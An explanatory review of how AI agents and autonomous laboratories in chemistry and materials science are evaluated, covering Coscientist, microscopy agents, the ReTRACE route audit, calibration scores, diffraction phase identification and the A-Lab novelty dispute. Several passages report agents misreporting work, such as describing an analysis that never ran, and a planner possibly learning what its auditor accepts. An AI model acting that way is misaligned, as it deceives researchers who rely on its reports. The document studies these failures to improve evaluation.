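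The team analysed the mixtures by gas chromatography-mass spectrometry, which separates the molecules and then weighs them and their fragments. The Suzuki mixture gave a signal at 9.53 minutes whose spectrum matched biphenyl, the expected product. The Sonogashira mixture gave a signal at 12.92 minutes whose spectrum showed the right mass and a fragment pattern very close to that of a pure sample. Because fragments depend on a molecule's structure, these spectra are better evidence of identity than the single masses in the ChemCrow study.

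The main article gives no yield for either reaction, so the signals could come from a nearly complete conversion or a poor one. In the Suzuki reaction, palladium can also join two molecules of the ingredient phenylboronic acid to each other, which also produces biphenyl. Running the reaction without the other coupling partner would show how much biphenyl forms this way, but the main article doesn't report such a control. The intended coupling probably still produced most of the biphenyl.

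Coscientist also had to identify the colours in three wells of a plate from their absorption spectra. It succeeded only after being prompted to think about how different colours absorb light. An account of the result that omitted this hint would overstate what the agent can do alone.

In a third test, Coscientist searched for reaction conditions with a high yield, but no robot ran these reactions. Boiko and colleagues used two published data sets that contain the yield for every combination, and looked up each of Coscientist's choices. They scored a choice as

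normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (highest yield − average yield)

so that the best combination scores 1 and random choice scores 0 on average. Within 20 attempts, GPT-4 scored higher than a standard Bayesian optimiser. Boiko and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 might have seen the data sets in training, although they would then have expected better first guesses.

Outside readers could check only part of this. Citing safety, the team postponed the full release of its data, code and prompts until the United States had regulations for such systems. The journal's reviewers could use Coscientist through a web application.

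### Agents at real instruments since 2025

Newer tests put agents in control of delicate instruments such as the atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a very fine tip. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) applied agents to this instrument. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes the design of one such system, in which one agent controls the microscope and another analyses the data. The first agent writes Python code that a tool runs directly. The second agent is not an independent checker, because it depends on the first to have measured the right thing.

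Operators of a scanning tunnelling microscope may spend a long time reshaping its tip until it gives clean images. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) reports that agents learned to do this under human guidance on a real microscope at 4.5 K. In two later runs, the agents received only a starting prompt and produced tips ready for measurements. Software checked each command against a list of permitted actions before the command reached the instrument.

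This is real evidence that the agent did the work, since a usable tip is hard to fake in a written account. But two successes are too few to show that it works reliably, because an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed twice in a row in one case out of four.

Larger benchmarks don't entirely solve this problem. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) compared agent designs and five language models on 53 microscopy tests. The best design used one agent with a heavily trimmed reference database, and a version with no database did about as well. The scores helped show whether an agent could do the tested tasks, but didn't necessarily predict how it would do on new ones. A laboratory therefore has to test an agent on the kind of work the laboratory does.

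*APEXA* (2026) describes a different failure at a synchrotron, a large facility that produces intense X-rays. The agents there reached their tools through a gateway that accepts only text and could drop a command without warning. The model could then describe the result of an analysis that had never run. A grader would pass this description even if it compared the claimed result with the expected one. A separate record from the tool itself, listing the commands it received and the files it produced, would show that the analysis had not run.

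### Why a fluent report is weak evidence

How much a grader's approval is worth depends on how often the grader approves wrong reports. Suppose that half of an agent's reports are right, and that a language-model grader approves 90% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones also read well. After an approval, the chance that a report is right is

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.55

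The approval raises the chance that the report is correct from 50% to 55%. A chemist's approval would raise it from 50% to 90% if the chemist approved the same share of correct reports but only 10% of wrong ones. Approval from a second copy of the language model would add almost nothing, because the copy would tend to approve the same wrong reports. AutoLabs's self-checks have a similar weakness.

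Missing data limit any grader, including a human one. If the agent omits the air bubble from the report on the caffeine sample, nobody can find it by reading the report more carefully.

In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) distinguish plausible text and good benchmark scores from evidence based on new experiments and independent replication. They add that neither a fluent explanation nor a correct product shows that a model understands the mechanism. ChemCrow's repeat runs illustrate this, because the products were right even when the explanation was wrong.

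In a mostly computational sample, Ding and colleagues found nine research systems that close the loop themselves. Only one of them used an external measurement to validate results within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

### ReTRACE: an automatic audit compared with a chemist

An automatic grader can be much better than EvaluatorGPT. *ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients a laboratory can buy. It also presents an audit for the resulting routes.

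The audit begins with fixed code, which rejects a route if it can't read a structure or if no step produces the target. The code also notes changes in ring size or the number of carbon atoms and passes them on as hints. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 then reads each step in a separate call and passes or fails it. If any step fails, the same model starts afresh and argues as strongly as it can that the chemistry would work. The route fails the audit only if this defence also fails.

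The defence keeps unusual but workable routes from being rejected too quickly. It does not catch bad steps that the model passes, because those steps are never reviewed again.

The audit shows that a finished plan may not be workable. Codex, a general-purpose agent, returned a route for 98.9% of the 190 targets in one benchmark, but only 32.1% of the targets had a route that passed. ReTRACE, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its planner, returned 1,250 routes for the same targets, and 497 of them failed. In 23% of the failures, carbon atoms appeared or vanished without explanation. In one case, a reaction that should have kept all 19 carbons had a product with 18. Code can count carbon atoms exactly, and Xie and colleagues suggest stricter automatic checks of this kind.

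To test the audit, a researcher with a background in synthetic chemistry judged 59 routes, which contained 274 steps.

| Unit | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 267 of 274 (97.4%) | 0.89 |
| Whole routes | 57 of 59 (96.6%) | 0.93 |
| Top-ranked routes only | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 0.91 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*P*_observed − *P*_chance) / (1 − *P*_chance)

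The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The correction matters when most steps pass, because two graders who passed nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. The step-level figures imply that the audit and the chemist would agree on about 77% of steps by chance and disagree on the other 23%. They actually disagreed on less than half that many.

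This is strong agreement, but the test probably overstates it. The only reviewer could see the audit's verdict and reasons while judging, and people tend to accept a well-argued verdict. The routes covered only six target molecules, and the team had selected some of them for review. Xie and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for a larger blind test with several chemists.

The team also trained a smaller planner, ReTRACE-27B, largely on examples that had passed the audit, then used the same audit to measure its progress. The number of targets whose top-ranked route passed rose from 11 to 23 out of 40, though some of this gain could reflect the planner learning what the auditor accepts. An early stage of the training showed that the planner could flag a flawed reaction in its text and still include it in the final route.

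As a check outside the audit, chemists made both target molecules in the laboratory and confirmed their structures, but they had to revise both plans. In the first plan, an unprotected acid group would have competed in one step, and a difficult coupling came too late. The revised main sequence had seven steps with yields between 52% and 89%, which multiply to an overall yield of about 6%. The experiments support the general outline of ReTRACE's plans, but they don't show that a robot could have followed the plans as written.

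### Measuring calibration

To measure how accurately an agent estimates the reliability of its answers, evaluators must have it state a probability with every claim and later find out which claims were right. A pass or fail grade alone doesn't measure this.

Suppose an agent identifies 20 samples, states 90% confidence each time, and is right 12 times. Its accuracy is 60%, which is 30 percentage points below its stated confidence. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because if each answer really had a 90% chance of being right, the agent would get 12 or fewer right only about once in 2,400 such tests.

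The Brier score combines the errors in a single number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Each of the 12 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the eight wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

(12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.33

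If the agent had stated 60% each time, the score would have been

(12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.24

The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 0.30 gap. But an agent that always stated 50% would score 0.25, so the well-calibrated 60% is hardly more useful than a coin toss. It doesn't tell the laboratory which samples to measure again. A more useful agent would give different answers different probabilities:

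| Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 20 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all 20 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 90% for ten, 30% for the other ten | 9 and 3 | 0.15 |

All three agents in the table are equally accurate. The laboratory could provisionally accept the third agent's first ten answers and spend its time checking the rest.

Chemists' grades alone can't measure how well an agent's stated probabilities match outcomes. The ChemCrow panel, for example, scored correctness, reasoning and completeness. Kumar and colleagues, whose review covers work up to September 2026, still list calibrated uncertainty among the conditions for reliable use.

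In Xie and colleagues' recent work on ReTRACE, a specialised program that rates the feasibility of chemical reactions gave a score near zero to a textbook removal of a common protecting group. The team therefore had a language model review low scores and raise any that seemed clearly mistaken. This changed 23.1% of the steps on one set of molecules and 10.7% on another. Models' confidence scores can evidently be too low as well as too high, and a loop that relied on the low scores would abandon good routes.

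Agreement between different prediction programs was a more useful signal. Steps proposed by only one program failed the audit 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for steps proposed by two programs and 0.2% for those proposed by three or more. A planner could use such figures to set its stated confidence, although they predict the audit's verdict and not the result of an experiment.

### A procedure for grading an agent

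A laboratory can combine these lessons in a test that it repeats whenever it changes the model, the tools or the instructions.

1. Write down the tasks, the number of runs and the standard for success before the first run. For the light-absorbing molecule, this would include the permitted distance from 369 nm.
2. Keep the answers away from the agent. Unpublished samples are better than published data, which the model may have seen in training or could find online. Include blanks and samples in which the expected product is absent, so that "nothing found" is sometimes the right answer.
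3. Run every task several times and keep all the runs. If an agent misreads its results in two runs out of five, a single run has a 60% chance of looking fine, but five clean runs in a row have only an 8% chance.
4. Have the agent state a probability for each claim before anyone tells it the result.
5. Give the graders the original instrument files and the tools' own records, and have them reach a conclusion from the data before they read the agent's report. Audit agents that trace claims to files can help with the search.
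6. Use at least two experts who don't know which system wrote a report and can't see each other's grades or an automatic verdict. Rewrite the reports in a common style, but have someone check that the rewriting hasn't corrected or removed any mistakes.
7. Count every attempt, including crashes, missing answers and runs that needed a hint. If an agent attempts 20 tasks, crashes on four and gets 12 of the other 16 right, its success rate is 60%. Leaving out the crashes would raise it to 75%.

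## Checking that the measurements identify the product

An agent can report its instrument files accurately and still name the wrong substance, because different substances can give nearly the same data. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how A-Lab estimates the target compound's share of the powder and tries new recipes until that share exceeds 50% or the recipes run out. If the software mistakes another compound for the target, the search stops too early.

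### From a diffraction pattern to a named phase

A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the distances between its layers of atoms. The heights of the peaks in the measured pattern depend on which atoms the crystal contains and where they are.

A-Lab now uses a program called Dara to separate the overlapping patterns of a mixed powder. Fei, McDermott and colleagues describe it in *Dara* (2025). The program first searches a database of crystal structures for those that contain only elements present in the sample. It then removes duplicates and structures that calculations show to be very unstable. The remaining structures are its model library, the fixed set from which it can choose. A typical search at Berkeley involved 281 structures.

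The next step is peak matching. Dara calculates where each candidate's peaks should be and compares them with the measured ones:

score = (matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) / total measured intensity

Each term is a sum of peak intensities. "Missing" peaks, which appear in the measurement but not in the candidate's pattern, are penalized lightly because another phase might explain them. "Extra" peaks, which appear only in the candidate's pattern, are penalized more because a phase that is present should show its strong peaks. A peak at the correct angle counts fully as a match even if its height is wrong by more than a factor of five, so a good score only means that the candidate is worth checking further.

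That closer look is Rietveld refinement, which calculates a complete diffraction pattern from structural models of the phases. It then fits this pattern to the measured one by adjusting quantities such as the dimensions of the crystal's repeating unit, the peak widths and the amount of each phase. Dara adds one phase at a time, up to five, and stops when another phase no longer improves the fit enough.

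The phase fractions come from the refined amounts, which Dara scales to add up to 100%, leaving no share for anything outside the model. If half of a powder is glass, which has no sharp peaks, a reported target share of 60% means the true share is 30%.

### Why a good fit can be wrong

A common measure of the fit is the weighted-profile residual:

R_wp = √[ Σ *w* (*y*_obs − *y*_calc)² / Σ *w* *y*_obs² ]

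Here *y*_obs is the measured intensity at one angle, *y*_calc is the calculated intensity, and *w* is a weight that gives noisier points less influence. The sums run over all measured angles. An R_wp of zero would mean a perfect match.

A low value can hide a missing phase, because strong peaks and the background dominate the sums. Suppose that a pattern has 4,000 points with a background of 100 counts each, and that the peaks add 600,000 counts, for a total of one million. With the usual weight, *w* = 1/*y*_obs, the denominator is simply this total. Even a correct model leaves the random scatter of the counts, which adds about 1 per point to the numerator:

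R_wp = √(4,000 / 1,000,000) = 6.3%

Now suppose that the model lacks a weak peak that is 20 points wide and 30 counts high. Each of those points adds about 30²/130, or 6.9, to the numerator:

R_wp = √(4,138 / 1,000,000) = 6.4%

The weak peak contains 600 counts, about 12 times the expected scatter, so it is real. It could be the only sign of a second phase, but leaving it out of the model raises R_wp by only 0.1 percentage points. A 3% error at one point with 30,000 counts would add 27 to the numerator of R_wp, four times as much as a point in the omitted peak.

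A higher background makes R_wp look even better. With 1,000 background counts per point instead of 100, the correct model's R_wp would fall to 2.9%, although weak peaks would be harder to see. A laboratory therefore can't use one R_wp limit for all its samples.

Different structures can also fit equally well. Fei and colleagues show this with a powder that contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen. Dara found four sets of phases that fit the measured pattern, with R_wp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four included the same two main phases, but the third phase could be silicon dioxide, a cobalt oxide or silicate, a cobalt aluminate, or a sodium cobalt oxide. Each of these candidates has a strong peak near 36.5°, as did the measured pattern, and peaks from the main phases covered most of the other peaks that could have distinguished the candidates. The cobalt also raised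 the background, which probably helped keep all four R_wp values low.

Adding a phase gives the software more quantities to adjust, so the fit can improve even if the sample doesn't contain that phase. *Scalable machine learning framework for multiphase identification from powder X-ray diffraction* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a test of GALAXI, a program that screens candidate phases with neural networks before passing them to a modified version of Dara. GALAXI reported both Li₂TiO₃ and LiTiO₂ for a pattern of pure Li₂TiO₃, because including LiTiO₂, which has a similar structure, improved the fit.

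A less symmetric structural model is easier to fit to the data because it has more adjustable values. A cubic crystal's repeating unit has one adjustable length, while the least symmetric crystals have three lengths and three angles. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, recommend choosing the more symmetric of two models if both fit about equally well.

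Results from another program suggest that R_wp and correctness can be only loosely related. In *MatDiffract*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the program on 875 patterns of single minerals. Refining and reranking the candidates lowered the median R_wp of the top answer from 9.54% to 5.32%, but raised the share of correct top answers only from 89.0% to 91.3%.

### When two elements share a site

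Many crystals have compositional disorder, which means that two or more elements share one type of site at random. In table salt, NaCl, potassium can replace some of the sodium. Each metal site then holds either sodium or potassium, and crystallographers describe the sites as, for example, 70% sodium and 30% potassium. The diffraction pattern still looks much like that of pure NaCl, but the peaks differ slightly in position and height.

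In an ordered crystal, each element has its own sites. Ordering usually makes the repeating unit larger or less symmetric, which can add peaks to the diffraction pattern or change the heights of existing ones. In one oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, Leeman and colleagues calculate that ordering the magnesium and nickel would raise a peak at 18.4° from 33% to 59% of the height of the strongest peak. An ordinary diffraction measurement should detect this difference.

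X-ray diffraction can't reliably show whether two elements are ordered or disordered in a crystal if they scatter X-rays almost equally. Scattering depends on the number of electrons, and neutral tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51. Leeman and colleagues compared a predicted ordered compound, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, with a known disordered one, Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, and the calculated patterns are almost identical. The two compounds also contain the same elements in the same proportions, since doubling the second formula gives the first. Neither a diffraction pattern of this quality nor a measurement of the composition would tell them apart.

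The mistake can start before the experiment, with the choice of target. Databases of computed materials, such as the Materials Project, from which A-Lab took its targets, represent every compound as ordered, because the calculations can't put 70% of an atom on a site. A laboratory may take an ordered compound from such a database as its target but make the known disordered version. If its model library lacks the disordered structure, the software will fit the ordered one, obtain a low R_wp and report a new compound. Leeman and colleagues allege that this happened repeatedly in A-Lab's work. A laboratory that calls a compound new only because it is ordered has to show that it is ordered.

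Peak positions can sometimes reveal the composition of a mixed crystal. Fei and colleagues heated chromium and manganese oxides together and found a phase that matched two known compounds, whose repeating units measure 8.435 and 8.479 Å (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre). The refined value for the phase they found was between these, at 8.454 Å. This suggests that the crystal contained equal amounts of manganese and chromium, as the starting mixture did, so identifying it as either known compound would have been slightly wrong.

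### Mobile robots that combine two measurements

Chemists often identify molecules by combining mass spectrometry, which weighs them, with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), whose signals reflect the surroundings of atoms such as hydrogen. The mobile robotic chemist of 2020 measured only the amount of hydrogen gas that a catalyst produced. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system from the same University of Liverpool laboratory, in which robots carry samples from a synthesis machine to a mass spectrometer and a benchtop NMR instrument. People can use these instruments between the robots' visits.

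Software passes or fails each measurement using criteria that chemists set beforehand. In one experiment, the system tried to make six molecules from simple ingredients. A reaction passed the NMR test if its spectrum differed sufficiently from the combined spectra of the ingredients, and it passed the mass test if the expected mass was among the main signals. Five reactions passed both tests. The system then repeated these five on a larger scale, confirmed that the new data resembled the old, and used the products in further reactions.

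The software checked the products of those further reactions with only the mass test, because the NMR spectra were too crowded. One molecule unexpectedly closed into a ring that contained the same atoms as the intended product. The two had the same mass, so the test could not distinguish them. A person noticed the difference by interpreting the stored NMR data as evidence of structure, and X-ray diffraction on a single crystal confirmed it. The earlier NMR rule would probably have missed the ring too, because it checked only whether the ingredients had changed.

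In another experiment, the robots looked for cage-like assemblies of metal ions and organic molecules that could hold a smaller molecule inside. Since nobody knew which assemblies would form, the chemists calculated 1,110 possible mass signals and required the mass spectrum to show at least two from the same assembly. The NMR spectrum had to contain about as many peaks as the ingredients' spectra combined, but in different positions, which favours a single symmetric product over a mixture. Either test alone gave false positives. Two of the 18 combinations of ingredients passed both tests, and both matched assemblies that chemists already knew.

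The software ordered six repeats of each hit before testing whether the hit could hold other molecules. These repeats can rule out an accident, such as contamination of a single vial, but not an error that all the runs share.

Chemists who later inspected the data from the first experiment largely agreed with the software's decisions. But a pass-or-fail rule doesn't distinguish a narrow pass from a clear one, and it can discard an unusual product that fails one test. In the search for cages, a mixture called Screening 9 passed the NMR test, but none of its mass signals matched the list. Its structure is still unknown, partly because attempts to grow suitable crystals failed. The team could study it only because the system had saved the data from rejected reactions.

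Software can also preserve uncertainty instead of reducing each measurement to a pass or fail. *Digitizing chemical discovery with a Bayesian explorer for interpreting reactivity data* describes a robotic platform with 20 reaction flasks that combines NMR, mass spectrometry and liquid chromatography. A probabilistic algorithm interprets the data and recommends which ingredients to mix next.

### How much a second test adds

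The value of a positive test depends on how likely the product was beforehand. Suppose that a recipe has a 10% chance of producing the target. A test detects the target in 90% of the samples that contain it, and gives a false positive in 10% of those that don't. After a positive result, the probability that the target is present is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.50

So a test that is right 90% of the time leaves the identification at even odds.

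A second test with the same error rates starts from 50%. If it is independent and also positive, the probability becomes

(0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.90

Independence here means that a sample that fooled the first test is no more likely than others to fool the second. Two programs that analyse the same diffraction pattern don't meet this condition. If another compound has peaks at the same angles as the target, both programs will see those peaks. Suppose that 1,000 samples go through the first test, and that a second program repeats most of its mistakes:

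| Samples that tested positive every time | With the target | Without it | Share with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After an independent second test | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| After a second program analyses the same pattern | 85 | 80 | 52% |

The figures in the last row are invented, but GALAXI's mistake with LiTiO₂ shows how this can happen. The neural network gave the absent phase a probability of 0.999, and the refinement then accepted it too. Both analyses used the same pattern, and the two structures are similar.

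Even a different instrument helps only if it can distinguish the remaining explanations. A composition measurement can distinguish two compounds that have the same structure but different elements. It can't show whether the starting powders reacted, because an unreacted mixture can contain the same elements in the same proportions as the target. Diffraction should easily show whether the powders reacted.

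### Programs that report probabilities or several answers

A program can avoid overconfidence by stating a probability for its answer or by listing all the answers that fit. CrystalShift, presented in *Probabilistic Phase Labeling and Lattice Refinement for Autonomous Material Research* (Chang, Ament and colleagues, 2023), is an early example of the first approach. It fits many combinations of phases to a pattern and calculates a probability for each.

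The team tested its calibration on three sets of 10,000 simulated patterns with different amounts of noise. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated probability and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = (1/*N*) Σ *n* × |share correct − average stated probability|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. When the noise differed from the level used for calibration, CrystalShift's error was 3 to 50 times lower than those of two neural-network programs. The correct phases were always among the five candidates, which made the test somewhat easier. On a real sample, the probabilities apply only if the correct phases are in the library. Otherwise, a wrong combination can receive a high probability just because the alternatives fit even worse.

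CrystalShift's calibration uses temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of each candidate's likelihood by a number β. If two candidates are equally plausible beforehand and their log-likelihoods differ by 4, the better one has a probability of 98% without scaling. Setting β to 0.25 lowers that probability to 73% without changing the candidates' order. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) describes an autonomous search that uses CrystalShift with this correction.

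GALAXI has a separate neural network for each phase, which estimates the probability that the phase is present. In a test with 365 candidate phases, the program flagged every phase with a probability above 0.5. If those probabilities had been calibrated, more than half of the flagged phases would have been present, but only 18% were. The team had trained the networks to miss as few phases as possible and relied on the refinement to remove false ones. After refinement, 94.1% of the reported phases were present, and the program had found 92.9% of the phases in the samples.

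The way a sample lies in its holder can also cause errors in these networks' results. Molybdenum trioxide forms flat crystals that tend to lie the same way, which changes the heights of the peaks. GALAXI gave the correct phase a probability of only 0.052, so a laboratory that relied on this result would have rejected a correct identification. After one minute of milling, which makes the orientations more random, the probability rose to 0.998.

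Recent tests of four programs give very different error rates, partly because the tests use different definitions of a correct answer. Yadav, Cheng and Doucet (2026) introduced RADAR-PD in *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning*.

| Program | Samples | Result | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 20 mixtures of two or three known powders | 18 correct with 2-minute scans, all 20 with 8-minute scans | Every phase found and no false ones |
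| GALAXI | 61 patterns with one to four phases | 94.1% of reported phases present, 92.9% of real phases found | Each phase separately |
| RADAR-PD | 291 minerals | 79.7%, compared with 64.3% for Dara | Any reported phase matches the reference |
| MatDiffract | 875 single minerals and 40 mixtures | 91.3% for single minerals, 85.0% for two phases, 70.0% for three | The top answer is completely right |

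Dara's perfect score on 20 mixtures and its 64.3% on minerals can both be accurate. Minerals vary more than commercial powders, and Yadav and colleagues counted it as a failure when Dara returned no answer. Their comparison also has weaknesses. A program that reports more phases has more chances to match the reference, and GPT-4 both helped choose the reference phases and judged the matches. The team kept only minerals whose reference phase gave a good refinement, which probably removed many difficult cases.

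The best reference answers come from mixtures of ingredients weighed out beforehand, as in Dara's test. Wang and colleagues instead used an expert's refinement of each mixture's pattern. This is reasonable because powders can change during preparation, but an expert and a program can misread the same pattern in the same way.

Real reaction products are harder to identify than mixtures of bought powders. Fei and colleagues made 20 such products in A-Lab and counted how many patterns had an explanation for every peak. An expert who could use Dara's suggestions fully explained 16 patterns, Dara alone explained 15, and Jade, a widely used commercial program, explained 7. Dara also failed on the four patterns that the expert could not fully explain, possibly because they contained phases that no database lists. Explaining every peak does not guarantee that the phases are correct, as the four explanations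 of the cobalt sample show.

A larger library doesn't solve this problem by itself. When Tong and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 21 to 365, the F1 score of their modified Dara without the neural networks fell from 0.929 to 0.817, because more wrong combinations could fit. With the networks, it fell only from 0.947 to 0.935. But all these tests measure how well programs recognise phases that somebody has already described, so they provide little evidence of how often a program would be right when it reports a new compound.

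### What to demand before naming a product

A reader should first ask for the plotted fit, which shows the measured pattern, the calculated pattern and the difference between them. Marks along the bottom show where each phase in the model should have peaks. A measured peak with no mark beneath it suggests a phase that the model leaves out, and a strong calculated peak missing from the measured pattern counts against the proposed phase. Weak peaks can look like background on a full-size plot, so the reader also needs an enlarged view.

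The laboratory should also list the alternatives it tried and how well each fitted. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing the starting materials, likely contaminants and any known compounds that the ingredients could form. For an ordered target, the list should include the disordered version. If known substances fit the pattern as well as a new one does, the laboratory has no grounds for claiming the new one.

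A composition measurement should come from the product itself. Leeman and colleagues warn that most methods average over a large part of the sample, so a mixture can give a result that fits none of its phases. A nearly pure sample avoids this problem. If the phases are hard to separate, an electron microscope with an X-ray detector may be able to measure individual grains. Identifying a molecule similarly requires its mass and an NMR spectrum that somebody has assigned to the proposed structure.

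No expert could inspect every result of a busy laboratory. By July 2025, Dara had processed 2,453 different patterns at Berkeley. But software can refer a result to an expert when a pattern has unexplained peaks, when several answers fit about equally well, or when two measurements disagree. A claim of a new compound should always go to an expert. Experts can also use knowledge that isn't built into the program. For example, Dara sometimes proposes metallic lithium or sodium because their few strong peaks are easy to match, although both metals react quickly in air.

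If the expert can't decide either, the laboratory can still report what the data support. For the cobalt sample, it could name the two main phases and list the four candidates for the third, leaving the third unidentified until somebody measures the composition of its grains.

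## The A-Lab claims, the critique and the 2026 correction

In November 2023, the A-Lab team reported that its laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71% according to Chemistry World. In March 2024, seven chemists concluded that none of the products was new. In January 2026, the team corrected its paper, changing the result to 36 compounds out of 57.

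The dispute is about whether the powder contained the target compound and, separately, whether anybody had made that compound before. A-Lab's record is much better on the first question than on the second.

### How A-Lab chose its targets and counted its successes

Szymanski and colleagues selected the targets from the Materials Project. They kept entries marked "theoretical", meaning the compound doesn't appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of measured crystal structures. Each target also had to be stable according to calculations, or miss stability by less than 10 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy.

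The team left out compounds that had fewer than three elements or contained radioactive, very rare or toxic ones. To make the targets new to A-Lab, it also removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 were expected to be stable in air, and from these the team chose the ones with readily available ingredients.

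One model proposed up to five recipes for each target by analogy with known compounds, and another proposed the temperature. If none passed the 50% threshold, an algorithm called ARROWS3 suggested new recipes. It recorded which pairs of substances reacted, and avoided intermediate products that would release little energy when they turned into the target.

This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first four recipes, at 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C, the same ingredients formed calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, which would release only 8 meV per atom when they combined into the target. ARROWS3 then tried ingredients whose reactions it had not yet observed. One set formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 meV per atom when it reacted with calcium oxide to form the target. At 1,000 °C, this recipe gave a powder with 75% of the target, so the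 software stopped.

A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their target by the corrected count. To identify the products, the team trained a neural network for each target on diffraction patterns simulated from the target's computed structure and from ICSD structures with the same elements. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections switched off at random, and chose the most common answer. Its confidence was the share of versions that gave that answer. But all 100 versions were trained on the same structures, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence.

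Another program then refined the fit. Szymanski and colleagues explain in the paper's supplement that they trained this program to reach a low R_wp in few steps. They trained it on eight patterns of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of two compounds. This was little preparation for targets with up to six elements, whose powders could contain several phases.

If the automated fit was poor, a person took over. When the team suspected that elements were sharing sites, it replaced the target's ordered structure with a disordered one. It still counted the synthesis as a success if the crystal structure and overall composition stayed the same.

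### Four errors and the team's answers

Robert Palgrave of University College London first raised his objections on X, soon after the paper appeared. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then asked him to work with her on a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World. For the resulting critique, Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measured patterns from the published plots. They acknowledge that this gave poorer data than the originals and don't claim that their own fits are definitive.

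The critique covers 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, with the target making up more than half of the powder. It identifies at least one of four errors in 35 of them.

In 18 cases, the fit was too poor to support the claim. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the published fit left many clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with four known substances. Two were unreacted starting materials, and the others were BaSnO₃ (44% by weight) and BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ (21%). BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ has the same composition as the target, but its tin and zirconium share sites at random. If this fit is right, A-Lab made some of the target in a disordered form, but less than half the amount required by its own 50% rule.

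The A-Lab team responded to criticism of its fits by refining all the patterns again by hand. Szymanski and colleagues now acknowledge that many samples contain prominent by-products, which they attribute to incomplete reactions, but they maintain that the automated analysis is generally reliable at identifying the main phase.

In eight cases, the team had fitted a different structure from the one in the Materials Project. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which should produce a peak near 21.1°. The measured pattern has no such peak, and the structure file that the team published has the two metals mixed at random. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can mix in any proportion, and the length of the crystal's repeating unit changes almost linearly with the amount of nickel. It is 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide and 4.203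 Å in the team's file:

nickel share = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

This is close to the one quarter in Mg₃NiO₄, so the composition was probably right. But the product belonged to a series that chemists had studied for many years. The team had described its use of disordered structures in the paper's methods section and still counts such products as successes. Its corrected supplement cites a 1992 study of the same series that covered this composition.

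The most common error, in 24 of the 36 cases, was claiming an ordered compound without evidence that its elements were ordered. Leeman and colleagues therefore estimate that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds. For example, the pattern for MgTi₂NiO₆ fits a known compound in which magnesium and nickel share sites, together with 2% nickel oxide. Ordering the two metals would change the peak heights so little that they consider it exceptionally hard to detect from such a pattern. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering would add a peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

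The A-Lab team replies that it never required the products to be ordered. Because the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, the team counts a product as the target whether it is ordered or disordered.

Three of the compounds were already in the ICSD. One was MnAgO₂, whose structure entered the database in 2021. According to the team's corrected supplement, other researchers had described its synthesis in 2007. The team replied that such compounds were new to A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues objected that this made the paper's title and abstract, which referred to "novel materials", highly misleading.

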